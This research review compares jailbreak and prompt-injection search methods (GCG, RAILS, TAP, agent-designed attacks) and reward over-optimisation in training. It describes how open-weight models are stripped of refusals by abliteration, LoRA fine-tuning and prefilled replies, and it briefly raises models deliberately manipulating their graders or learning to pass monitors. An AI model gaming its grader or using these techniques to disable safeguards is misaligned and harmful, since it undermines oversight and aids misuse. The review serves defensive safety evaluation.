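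Ciosek and colleagues predicted the gradient from the model's internal state instead of computing it, mainly to save time. Their results also show how much an accurate gradient helps when small steps are possible. On Qwen3-4B, ten steps along the predicted gradient succeeded on only 3.9% of requests, compared with 35.6% for the exact gradient. But later experiments showed that in token searches, an attacker can replace the gradient with random choices and lose little or nothing.

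The attacks through images and embeddings suggest that the discreteness of text protects these models more than their training does. They don't prove that a matching text attack exists for every request, because an attacker can reach embeddings that no sequence of tokens produces. An attack on embeddings also can't be used against a hosted chatbot, which accepts only ordinary inputs.

### Random swaps in place of gradients

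Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes and revises readable attacks on another. They tested prompt injections on agents working in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. Against Qwen3-4B, universal injections from GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, and those from TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time. Each universal injection took about 21.9 hours with GCG and 2.4 hours with TAP on one high-end graphics processor.

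This result is only weak evidence about gradients themselves, because TAP used GPT-5 to write its attacks. GPT-5 can readily produce persuasive language, which a search over single tokens can find only by chance. When Hofer and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-mini instead, TAP's universal success rate fell to 10.7%, well below GCG's. In the email and file tasks, universal GCG did at least as well as TAP even when TAP used GPT-5.

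They also ran a cleaner test that changed only how GCG proposes swaps, choosing them at random instead of from the gradient's shortlist. The rounds, the number of candidates and the exact measurements stayed the same. On the messaging and email tasks, the standard version succeeded about 25% of the time and the random version about 33%. Over four runs, the random version succeeded at least once on about 67% of the task pairs, and the standard version on about 50%. These results suggest that the gradient contributed little, though 40 task pairs are too few to establish that random proposals are better.

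Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, had reached the same conclusion with tighter controls. They used the test setting of SecAlign and StruQ, two defences that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions inside data. For 50 examples they ran GCG with its usual 500 rounds of 512 candidates, then ran it again from the same starting suffix with a shortlist of 256 random tokens for each position instead of tokens chosen by gradient. The two runs in a pair could differ a lot in either direction, but the differences shrank when averaged over several pairs per example. The lowest loss with gradients was then on average only 0.2 below the lowest loss without them, far less than the standard deviation of 2.5 across examples. They compared losses rather than success rates, but gradients should help most directly with lowering the loss.

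Nurlanov and colleagues built an attack called RAILS, which randomly changes tokens in the current suffix, measures the loss of each new version and moves to the best one. It needs the model's logits but no gradients, so score access is enough if the service returns the probabilities of the target tokens. With 20-token suffixes and about 250,000 measurements each, the core of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama 2 7B and GCG on 45%. The margins of error were four and five points respectively, so the two performed about equally well.

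The full version of RAILS reached 80%, mostly by dealing with the proxy problem. It saves every suffix it has measured, then selects 100, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It runs these on the model, and a judge checks which ones produce harmful answers. A stricter loss, which penalises the first departure from the target opening, added only about three points. Choosing the final suffix more carefully therefore added more than ten times the three-point difference between GCG and random search. Nurlanov and colleagues didn't add this selection step to GCG, which would probably have gained from it too.

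### Attacks designed by AI agents

Gradients look much more valuable in *Claudini* (2026), a project that had AI agents design attack algorithms. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent started with 33 published attacks, their scores and a script for testing new ones with a fixed amount of compute. It then proposed an algorithm, wrote and ran the code, and used the result to plan the next version. A run usually went through about a hundred versions.

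One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that judges whether a message breaks a written policy. A successful suffix makes it skip its reasoning and label a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack, an improved form of GCG, succeeded on 19 of the 40. The best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded on 30 and 32.

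The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The agents developed their algorithms only on other models, for an artificial task in which a 15-token suffix had to make the model output ten random tokens. The best algorithms still succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B. The best earlier attack, with its settings carefully tuned, succeeded on 82%.

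The random-token task also allows a direct comparison of methods, because a search cannot exploit the meaning of the target. *Claudini* removed jailbreak-specific features, such as judges and hand-written templates, from the attacks that had them, and gave every method the same computing budget. The scores below are losses averaged over five models, so lower is better. PRS is a random search that normally starts from a hand-written template, and COLD-Attack normally tries to keep its text fluent.

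| Method | Uses gradients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent-designed methods | Yes | 1.85 |
| GCG with tuned settings | Yes | 3.26 |
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 9.24 |
| GBDA | Yes | 11.01 |
| PRS | No | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 |
| COLD-Attack | Yes | 17.77 |

The scores of GCG and RAILS differ by 8.6 on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 5,000 in probability. If anything, the budget favoured RAILS, since a method that computes no gradients can use all of it for measurements. Using gradients did not guarantee a good score, since COLD-Attack uses them and came last. But all the methods that scored well use gradients, and the four methods that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free scored between 10.5 and 15.7.

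### Gradients or algorithms?

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. A jailbreak needs the model to produce a likely-sounding opening, and many suffixes may achieve this, so random swaps have a fair chance of finding one. Pandya and colleagues targeted a single word that was already in the attacker's instruction. Ten random tokens are much harder to obtain because few suffixes will work and most swaps do nothing useful, so even a poor gradient-based shortlist of swaps could save a lot of searching. This would explain why RAILS matches GCG on Llama 2 jailbreaks but falls far behind on random tokens, though nobody in these studies tested the explanation directly.

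Much of the weakness also lies in how GCG uses gradients. The random-swap experiments show only that gradients add little when used to rank single swaps by their effect on the probability of a fixed target. Pandya and colleagues got more out of white-box access by changing the loss. Language models contain many attention heads, components that set how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Their attack, ASTRA, first looks for tokens that draw the most influential heads towards the injected instruction, then continues with ordinary GCG. It uses gradients to decide which heads matter and to shortlist swaps. Against a Llama 3 8B model with the SecAlign defence, ASTRA succeeded in 57.5% of 40 test cases and GCG in 32.5%, each with 25 tokens. Pandya and colleagues did not try ASTRA with random swaps, so the gain may come more from the new loss than from its gradient, though computing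 that loss also requires access to the model's internals.

The best agent-designed method for random tokens supports the same conclusion. It builds on a technique that treats each position as a mixture of tokens, moves the mixture in small steps along the gradient and gradually forces it towards a single token. GBDA, which belongs to the same family, solved only 3.1% of the cases that Carlini and colleagues built in 2023. That family has since produced one of the strongest white-box attacks, even though attackers have the same access to the model as before.

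The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. The most original additions were ways to escape dead ends, such as replacing a few tokens at random when progress stops, and these use no gradients. Tuning also mattered. An automatic search over GCG's settings cut its loss from 4.43 to 3.26, the same loss that the attack of Xu and colleagues, which ranks tokens better, reached with default settings. Comparing an untuned attack of one kind, gradient or black-box, with a carefully designed attack of the other can therefore mislead.

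An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target, so it put the target itself into the starting suffix, where the model could copy it. On Qwen-2.5-7B this reduced the loss on new targets to 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the best genuine search and 7.62 for GCG. The researchers excluded the trick because it exploited the artificial task, and it did poorly against Meta-SecAlign. Still, local searches from random starting points had missed this obvious solution. TAP probably owes its success to the same kind of advantage, since a language model can propose a whole meaningful sentence at once.

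The results so far suggest that the algorithms and their targets limit white-box attacks more than gradients do. They do not show how large the white-box advantage would be if white-box and black-box attacks both used the best possible methods. *Claudini* gave its agents a library of mostly gradient methods and did not ask them to improve a gradient-free attack separately, while RAILS nearly doubled its success rate without gradients by choosing its final suffixes better. Surviving GCG is also weak evidence that a defence is safe. SecAlign's developers reported almost no successful attacks using GCG with a 20-token suffix, but Pandya and colleagues raised GCG's success rate to 45% on one SecAlign model and 70% on another by allowing 35 tokens. *Claudini* therefore proposes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks that AI agents have designed against it.

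## Training processes that see exact gradients

A search for an adversarial prompt has to choose among discrete tokens, but training adjusts weights, which can change by any small amount. In supervised training, the developer picks a target answer and adjusts the weights to lower its negative log probability. Because the answer's tokens are fixed in advance, this loss is differentiable with respect to the weights, and one backward pass computes its exact rate of change for every weight.

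Training therefore resembles a white-box attack on whatever scores the model. If the loss rewards outputs that a classifier passes, each training step makes such outputs more likely, including those the classifier passes by mistake. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, gets no gradient from the scorer, which weakens the case that training is the strongest attack on a scorer.

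### Reinforcement learning only queries the grader

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers, and a grader gives each one a reward. The grader may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a program that checks whether code runs. The developer wants to raise the average reward over all possible answers y to a prompt x:

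J(w) = Σ_y p(y | x, w) · r(y)

The reward r(y) of a given answer does not depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities change with w:

∂J/∂w = Σ_y r(y) · ∂p(y | x, w)/∂w

Nobody can add up every possible answer. But the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∂p/∂w = p · ∂log p/∂w. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

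∂J/∂w = E[ r(y) · ∂log p(y | x, w)/∂w ]

This is the policy-gradient formula. The trainer samples some answers, computes how to change the weights to make each one more likely, multiplies each result by the answer's reward r, and averages the products. The formula does not contain the derivative of r.

The formula therefore works even if the reward is a step function. Suppose a grader returns 1 when an answer's quality passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, as with a defence that rounds pixel values. Suppose also that the policy has a single weight w and gives a passing answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The average reward is p, which changes smoothly with w and has slope p(1 − p). With probability p, a sampled answer passes and contributes 1 × (1 − p) to the estimate. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The estimate averages p(1 − p), which is the correct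 slope.

The trainer thus has full access to the policy's weights but sees only the grader's scores, or a single bit per answer if the grader just passes or fails it. For a language model, this limit remains even if the trainer has the reward model's weights, because the gradient cannot pass back through the random draw of a token. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that training methods for language models rely on policy gradients. The discreteness of tokens also hampers GCG, but here it blocks the gradient between the grader and the model.

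An attacker can use the same formula on a model whose internals they cannot access. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write attacks, updating its weights based on how well each attempt worked. One target was RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt. RPO's developers had found this prompt with a gradient search against earlier attacks. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient-based attack 96%, so access to the target's gradients gave no advantage.

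### Image generators trained both ways

Developers can train image generators with or without the scorer's gradient, which allows a direct comparison. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over perhaps 50 steps. Every intermediate value is continuous, so if the reward is differentiable, its gradient can pass back through the finished image and the denoising steps to the model's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this method DRaFT. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes DRaFT alongside AlignProp, which also computes the reward on the final image and sends the gradient back.

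*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) instead treated each noise-removing step as a choice and applied the policy-gradient formula. Its method, DDPO, needs only a score for each finished picture, so it can use rewards that have no gradient, such as the picture's size as a JPEG file. DRaFT needed a differentiable version of JPEG compression to train for the same goal.

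Clark and colleagues compared DDPO and DRaFT using a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty from 1 to 10. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, and DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster. DRaFT was faster because each reward query gives DDPO one number, while the gradient DRaFT uses contains 786,432 numbers for a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

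A less complete gradient can work better. Clark and colleagues got the best results for the computing power used by sending the gradient through only the last of the 50 steps. Each step multiplies the gradient by a matrix, and if each multiplication enlarges it by 10%, 50 steps make it about 117 times as large. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) name this explosion and the memory needed to store every step as the two main obstacles. Their methods also send the gradient through only some of the steps.

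Liang and colleagues compared newer methods of both kinds on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. MixGRPO uses policy gradients, while DRTune and LeapAlign use the reward's gradient. The preference score comes from a model of human taste, and the composition score is the share of pictures with the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Method | Gradient through the scorer | Preference score | Composition score |
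|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.308 | 0.654 |
| MixGRPO | No | 0.369 | 0.723 |
| DRTune | Yes | 0.388 | 0.710 |
| LeapAlign | Yes | 0.409 | 0.742 |

The preference scores exaggerate the value of gradients, because MixGRPO trained on three reward models while the other two methods trained only on the one that produced the score. The composition test is fairer because all three methods had the same reward, training prompts and number of iterations. In that test, MixGRPO finished between the two gradient methods. Exact gradients through the scorer clearly made training faster in 2023, but by 2026 they did not guarantee a better result.

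Both kinds of training can also over-optimise, raising the score while making the pictures worse. Clark and colleagues' models improved at first, then collapsed into producing very similar high-scoring images. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked this during training for beauty scores. DRaFT and ReFL, another method that uses the reward's gradient, reached high scores, but their pictures matched the prompts much less well and became much less varied. DDPO never reached comparable scores and still lost variety quickly. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) had to take its comparison images from versions of DRaFT and DDPO saved before they collapsed. *iADD* (2026) reports that DDPO's pictures become more cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rises.

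A trainer who can only query the scorer can recover some of the benefit of gradients by building a surrogate. Kang and colleagues treated the beauty scorer as a black box and gave each method the same number of queries. A policy-gradient method with a penalty for drifting from the original model reached a beauty score of 6.63. SEIKO trains a copy of the scorer on the query results and sends gradients through the copy. Its better version reached 7.80, but its pictures matched their prompts about as poorly as the policy-gradient method's (average match scores of −1.69 and −1.35, a difference well within the variation between runs). Kang and colleagues' own method also used a copy's gradients, and it reached 7.87 with a much better match score of 1.14. Training on gradients therefore doesn't always lead to over-optimisation, and the rest of the training method matters a great deal.

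### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

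They optimised with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, neither of which used the proxy's gradient. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing any weights. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

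For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score from 0 to 1. The best of n random answers has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for an ordinary answer. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Even with n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, the divergence is only about 10 nats.

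With d as the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own constants. For example, if best-of-n had α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would be 0.90 at n = 16 and peak at 1.00 near n = 148. It would return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

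Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The drop in gold score therefore depended more on how far a method raised the proxy score than on whether it changed any weights. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy performed better at the start but did not over-optimise more.

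These results date from the GPT-3 era, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve still fitted when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A policy can therefore over-optimise against a fixed set of preferences, even without a separate reward model.

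Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence in nats. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches about log M, and beyond that point the policy risks over-optimising. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

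Aouad and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified model, no policy can beat this limit, however it uses the preference data. Exact gradients through a reward model would therefore not help a trainer get past it. They make it easier to find answers that the reward model scores highly, but they add no information about what people prefer. Safeguards have the same problem, since training against a monitor can teach a model to pass the monitor's checks without behaving better.

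### Adversarial training

Defenders can use the same access to make a model more robust. Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst attack on each example, which Athalye and colleagues write as

min over w of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, w) ]

Here δ is a change to the input within a limit, such as ε per pixel. The inner search uses the input gradient to find an attack, as in projected gradient descent, and the outer step uses the weight gradient to make that attack fail. The trainer then repeats both steps because the new weights may be open to different attacks.

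Adversarial training made image classifiers partly robust. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, while five of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients fell to 5% or less. It was less accurate on unaltered images, at about 87% compared with 95% for an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues warned that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet and that training against one kind of change gave limited protection against others, as Square Attack later showed on MNIST.

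The quality of the inner search also seems to matter. Cascade adversarial training saves computing power by using attacks prepared on an earlier model and quick one-step attacks. A model trained this way kept only 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it, even though they allowed changes half as large.

The main difficulty in adversarially training language models is searching for an attack within each training step. A seven-step image attack adds seven gradient computations to each training step, but finding one suffix with a standard GCG run takes about 86,000 times as much compute as an ordinary training step on the same text. Searching over embeddings would take much less compute, but could waste it on inputs that no real text can produce.

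Developers therefore often train on a limited sample of known attacks instead of the worst case in the formula. The training examples for StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and the jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers came from a mixture of simple rules and automated searches. Nasr and colleagues broke all three fully or substantially. Adversarial training for language models has so far mostly protected against attacks similar to those in the training data.

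### Training compared with a deliberate attacker

Training has more access to the model than any search for a prompt does. It computes the exact local effect of every weight, repeats this over many steps and changes how the model responds to all later inputs. It is also not subject to account bans or query limits unless the model's developers choose to impose them.

A policy-gradient trainer often has weaker access to its scorer than a white-box attacker has to a classifier. The trainer receives one number for each answer, while an attacker with a copy of the classifier can read all its activations and gradients. The trainer may also get no useful signal about a rare flaw, since random samples can easily miss it. If no sampled answer earns a reward, every term in the policy-gradient estimate is zero and the weights do not change.

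Training also uses only the inputs its developers provide, and it usually minimises the average loss over them. A weakness on one prompt in a billion hardly affects that average, but an attacker needs only that one prompt. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for defences, where one successful attack shows that a defence can fail, while its developer has to show that no attack works.

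A training process has no aim beyond lowering its loss. It follows the local slope, so it can miss an exploit that would first require worse answers. A person can read how a safeguard works, guess where it will fail and build an attack around that guess. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended models. The participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special symbols, and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. A fixed set of older attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The competition shows how much people can achieve through deliberate attacks without exact gradients, though it does not compare them directly with training, since nobody trained a model against the same defences.

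A capable enough model could combine the two by deliberately manipulating its grader during training. Gao and colleagues expected their 2022 experiments to miss this because the models were too weak, and warned that their curves might not hold once models could do it. Models are now far more capable, so those curves are a poor guide to how such a model would behave.

Training is therefore the strongest adversary only for weaknesses that the training inputs trigger and that lower the loss when exploited. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model is less limited, because they get exact weight gradients and can choose both the training examples and the objective.

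## What open weights let an attacker change

Open weights help an attacker much more by letting them change the model than by helping them search for jailbreak prompts. The advantage in searching is limited because random token swaps sometimes work about as well as GCG's gradients. After removing the refusals from a downloaded model, an attacker can ask plain questions without having to add a jailbreak to every harmful request or find any new one that a later request might need.

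The attacker can leave out every safeguard that is not part of the model itself. They can then fine-tune the weights, suppress the internal activity that leads to refusals, or write the start of the model's replies.

### Running the model without its guards

Someone who downloads the main model can run it without a classifier, even if the developer published one with the weights, because the main model works the same without it. Probes that read the main model's activations are just as easy to leave out, so only the safeguards inside the weights remain. The developer cannot easily add protection later, either. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that once the files are widely copied, the developer has less control than it would with a hosted service over who uses the model, what they do with it and how well it is guarded.

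Whoever runs the model also controls the text it continues. Chat software normally ends the prompt with a marker that opens the model's reply, and the model writes everything after it. An attacker can instead write the first few words of the reply, so that the model appears to agree, and let it continue from there. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it.

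An attacker who can write the opening of the model's reply doesn't need GCG to search for a prompt that produces it. Suppose that a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a particular agreeing phrase once in 10,000 tries, and goes on to answer in 80% of those cases. The phrase then leads to a harmful answer in 0.008% of replies, or in 80% if the attacker writes it. A model may still refuse after an agreeing opening, as Nurlanov and colleagues pointed out, and developers can train it to do so. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, including one that its developers had trained to refuse even after a harmful reply had begun.

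### The refusal direction

A researcher can treat a model's activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests tend to land in different parts of this space. Arditi and colleagues used this in 2024 to define a refusal direction, and Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, give the formula. It takes the activations a at the last token of n harmful and m harmless prompts, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

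v = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(harmful) − (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Together, these results suggest that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

An example with only two numbers per activation shows what the subtraction does. If harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones average (1, 1), then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The component of an activation a along this direction is a · v / |v|, which is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one. A new harmful request at (5, 5) has a component of 7. Removing all of it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component is zero. If the later layers produce a refusal only when this component is large, the model now answers the request.

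An attacker with the weights can remove the component every time the model runs, or edit the weights so that the layers no longer produce it. Computing v requires only two sets of prompts and one run of the model on each prompt, without gradients or example answers.

The refusal direction, v, also helps explain why some prompt attacks work. Ball and colleagues used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and measured how far each suffix reduced a prompt's component along v. The suffixes that also worked on other requests were mainly those that pushed the activations strongly against v. A successful prompt search therefore partly reproduces, through wording, a change that someone with the weights can make directly.

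Removing the direction can also damage the model, because other behaviour may depend on the same activations. The technique is popularly known as "abliteration". The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, says that its results are uncertain for the largest models and that it often degrades them.

### Fine-tuning refusals away

An attacker can fine-tune a model to stop refusing through ordinary supervised training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model then usually complies with other harmful requests too.

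A few training examples can be enough to undo refusal training, because it leaves most of what the model knows in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation by Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. A little further training on a task that needs a hidden ability brings it back.

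The attacker doesn't have to adjust every weight, either. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original table of weights W fixed and trains two narrow tables whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the attacker trains only 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. This greatly reduces the memory needed for training.

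In an early demonstration in 2023, Qi and colleagues jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 examples, according to Che and colleagues. GPT-3.5 is a hosted model, and Qi's team could alter it only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, made the broadest recent measurements. They tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. They scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they were. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to exclude models that had become compliant but useless. Without this condition, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest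 harmfulness score got only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples produced an average score of 0.82, and LoRA produced 0.81. The most effective method, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, averaged 0.84. An attack that optimised embeddings without changing the weights had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, so a business that adapts a model can weaken its safeguards by accident.

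Larger models were no harder to alter. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. The newest models tested are from the 2025 Qwen3 family, so the results do not cover the much larger open-weight models released since.

### Weight changes and prompt searches on the same models

Che and colleagues compared weight changes directly with prompt attacks. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B lose its knowledge of dual-use biology, which can serve medicine as well as weapons. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They attacked every model with five kinds of prompt attack, including GCG, and six kinds of tampering,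 which changed the model's weights or activations.

The table shows the original model and the best version from five of the eight methods. The last column gives conversation quality before any attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Biology score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
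| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The score averaged 28% across all eight methods before any attack. The best prompt attack raised it to 32%, and the best tampering attack to 61%. Tampering gave no advantage with the original model, which had nothing hidden to recover.

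The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the models. Che and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning as a cautious way to estimate how a model would do against future prompt attacks.

The fine-tuning also took far less computing. By the researchers' count, it needed 1 to 16 forward passes through the model and as many backward passes, while GCG needed 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes. Their settings include some fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps, but these hardly change the comparison. A single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Such a small amount of harmless text could hardly have taught the models so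 much dual-use biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The experiment may understate what prompt attacks can do. GCG ran for only 10 to 50 rounds instead of its usual 500, and every prompt attack had to work on any question, so none could be tailored to a specific one. All 65 models also came from the same original. But the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked the nine other versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which had been tuned to refuse harmful requests. Their fine-tuning attacks used 16 to 64 harmful examples and at most 16 steps.

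### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the weights themselves hard to misuse. The best-known method is Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It applies the idea of adversarial training to weights instead of inputs. In simplified form, the trainer looks for

min over w of [ H(A(w)) + λ · R(w) ]

A(w) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and H measures how much harmful ability the attacked model has. R is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much that error counts. The trainer attacks a copy of the model, checks how well the attack worked, adjusts the original weights to make the attack less effective, and repeats. In Che and colleagues' version, each of 200 training steps included a simulated attack of 16 steps.

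The trainer can simulate only a few short attacks, but a real attacker can choose any settings. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0. The attacker's loss falls gently, with a slope of −0.1, until w reaches 1, and falls steeply after that. An attacker whose step length is 0.1 moves w by 0.01 at a time, so after 16 steps w is only 0.16 and the defence seems to work. With a step length of 1, the attacker moves w by 0.1 at a time and reaches the steep part after ten steps.

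Qi and colleagues found failures of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) when they changed the settings of the attacks that defenders had used. O'Brien and colleagues report that both this study and one by Che and colleagues found that TAR models struggled to resist fine-tuning, wrote poorly and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments partly for these reasons.

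Later tests show that the result depends strongly on the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak form of LoRA fine-tuning, which allowed at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. No version of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of three models after full-strength LoRA fine-tuning.

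TAR partly succeeded, but it made the models much less capable. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the published TAR version of Llama 3 8B reached a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The TAR model tested by Che and colleagues resisted fine-tuning better than the others but could barely hold a conversation, so it would have been of little use to attackers or ordinary users.

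Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues (2025), which found that researchers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training and unlearning both try to suppress something the model has already learned. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on work by O'Brien and colleagues, argues that such suppression could plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. The alternative is to remove the dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it.

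O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning dual-use biology. They had a language model list key terms from a collection of papers on the subject, then searched their training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the total. A weaker version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to put harmless science back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. The models trained on filtered data knew little of the dual-use biology in the WMDP-Bio benchmark, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

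O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the lead author, writes that the models' performance could improve but stayed well below that of the unfiltered model. At its longest, this attack used more than 4,000 times as much text as one of Che and colleagues' 16-step attacks, which used at most about 65,000 tokens.

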